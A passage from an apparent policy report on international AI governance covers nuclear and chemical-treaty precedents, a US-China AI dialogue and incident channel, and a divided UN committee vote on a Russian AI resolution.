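Argentina and Brazil are an encouraging example of two rivals that rejected a treaty run by others but agreed to inspect each other. Both had secret nuclear programmes and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilian governments replaced military ones in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Equal treatment made the inspections easier to accept, and both countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

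Industry support can also help a treaty win approval. American chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 to 26. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to cooperate on AI risks, so a similar alliance is possible. But licensing would limit AI companies' main product, while the chemical companies did not sell the weapons that the convention banned.

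The attack on Hugging Face has so far led to appeals and a warning channel. It was serious, but it did not frighten governments as the Cuban missile crisis did. Waiting for a worse incident would be dangerous, because the one that persuades governments might do irreversible harm. Governments can prepare by developing inspection methods and agreeing on small steps that do not require either side to give up its lead.

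### The US-China dialogue and the UN meetings

The United States and China took one such step after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. They created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI". In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

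Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and assign technical staff. He added that the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the limited results of the summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

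Neither government has offered the other a veto. But a shared warning system would give both practice in handling sensitive reports, and common tests could later support an agreed standard for national licences. These steps require far less trust than letting each government approve the other's training runs.

The UN talks are wider and more divided. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while CNews reports 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. According to the Russian delegation, it also warns against letting a few companies and countries monopolise the technology.

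The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Approval would not create a licensing power, because Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind governments. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also a forum for discussion, is due to meet in New York in May 2027.
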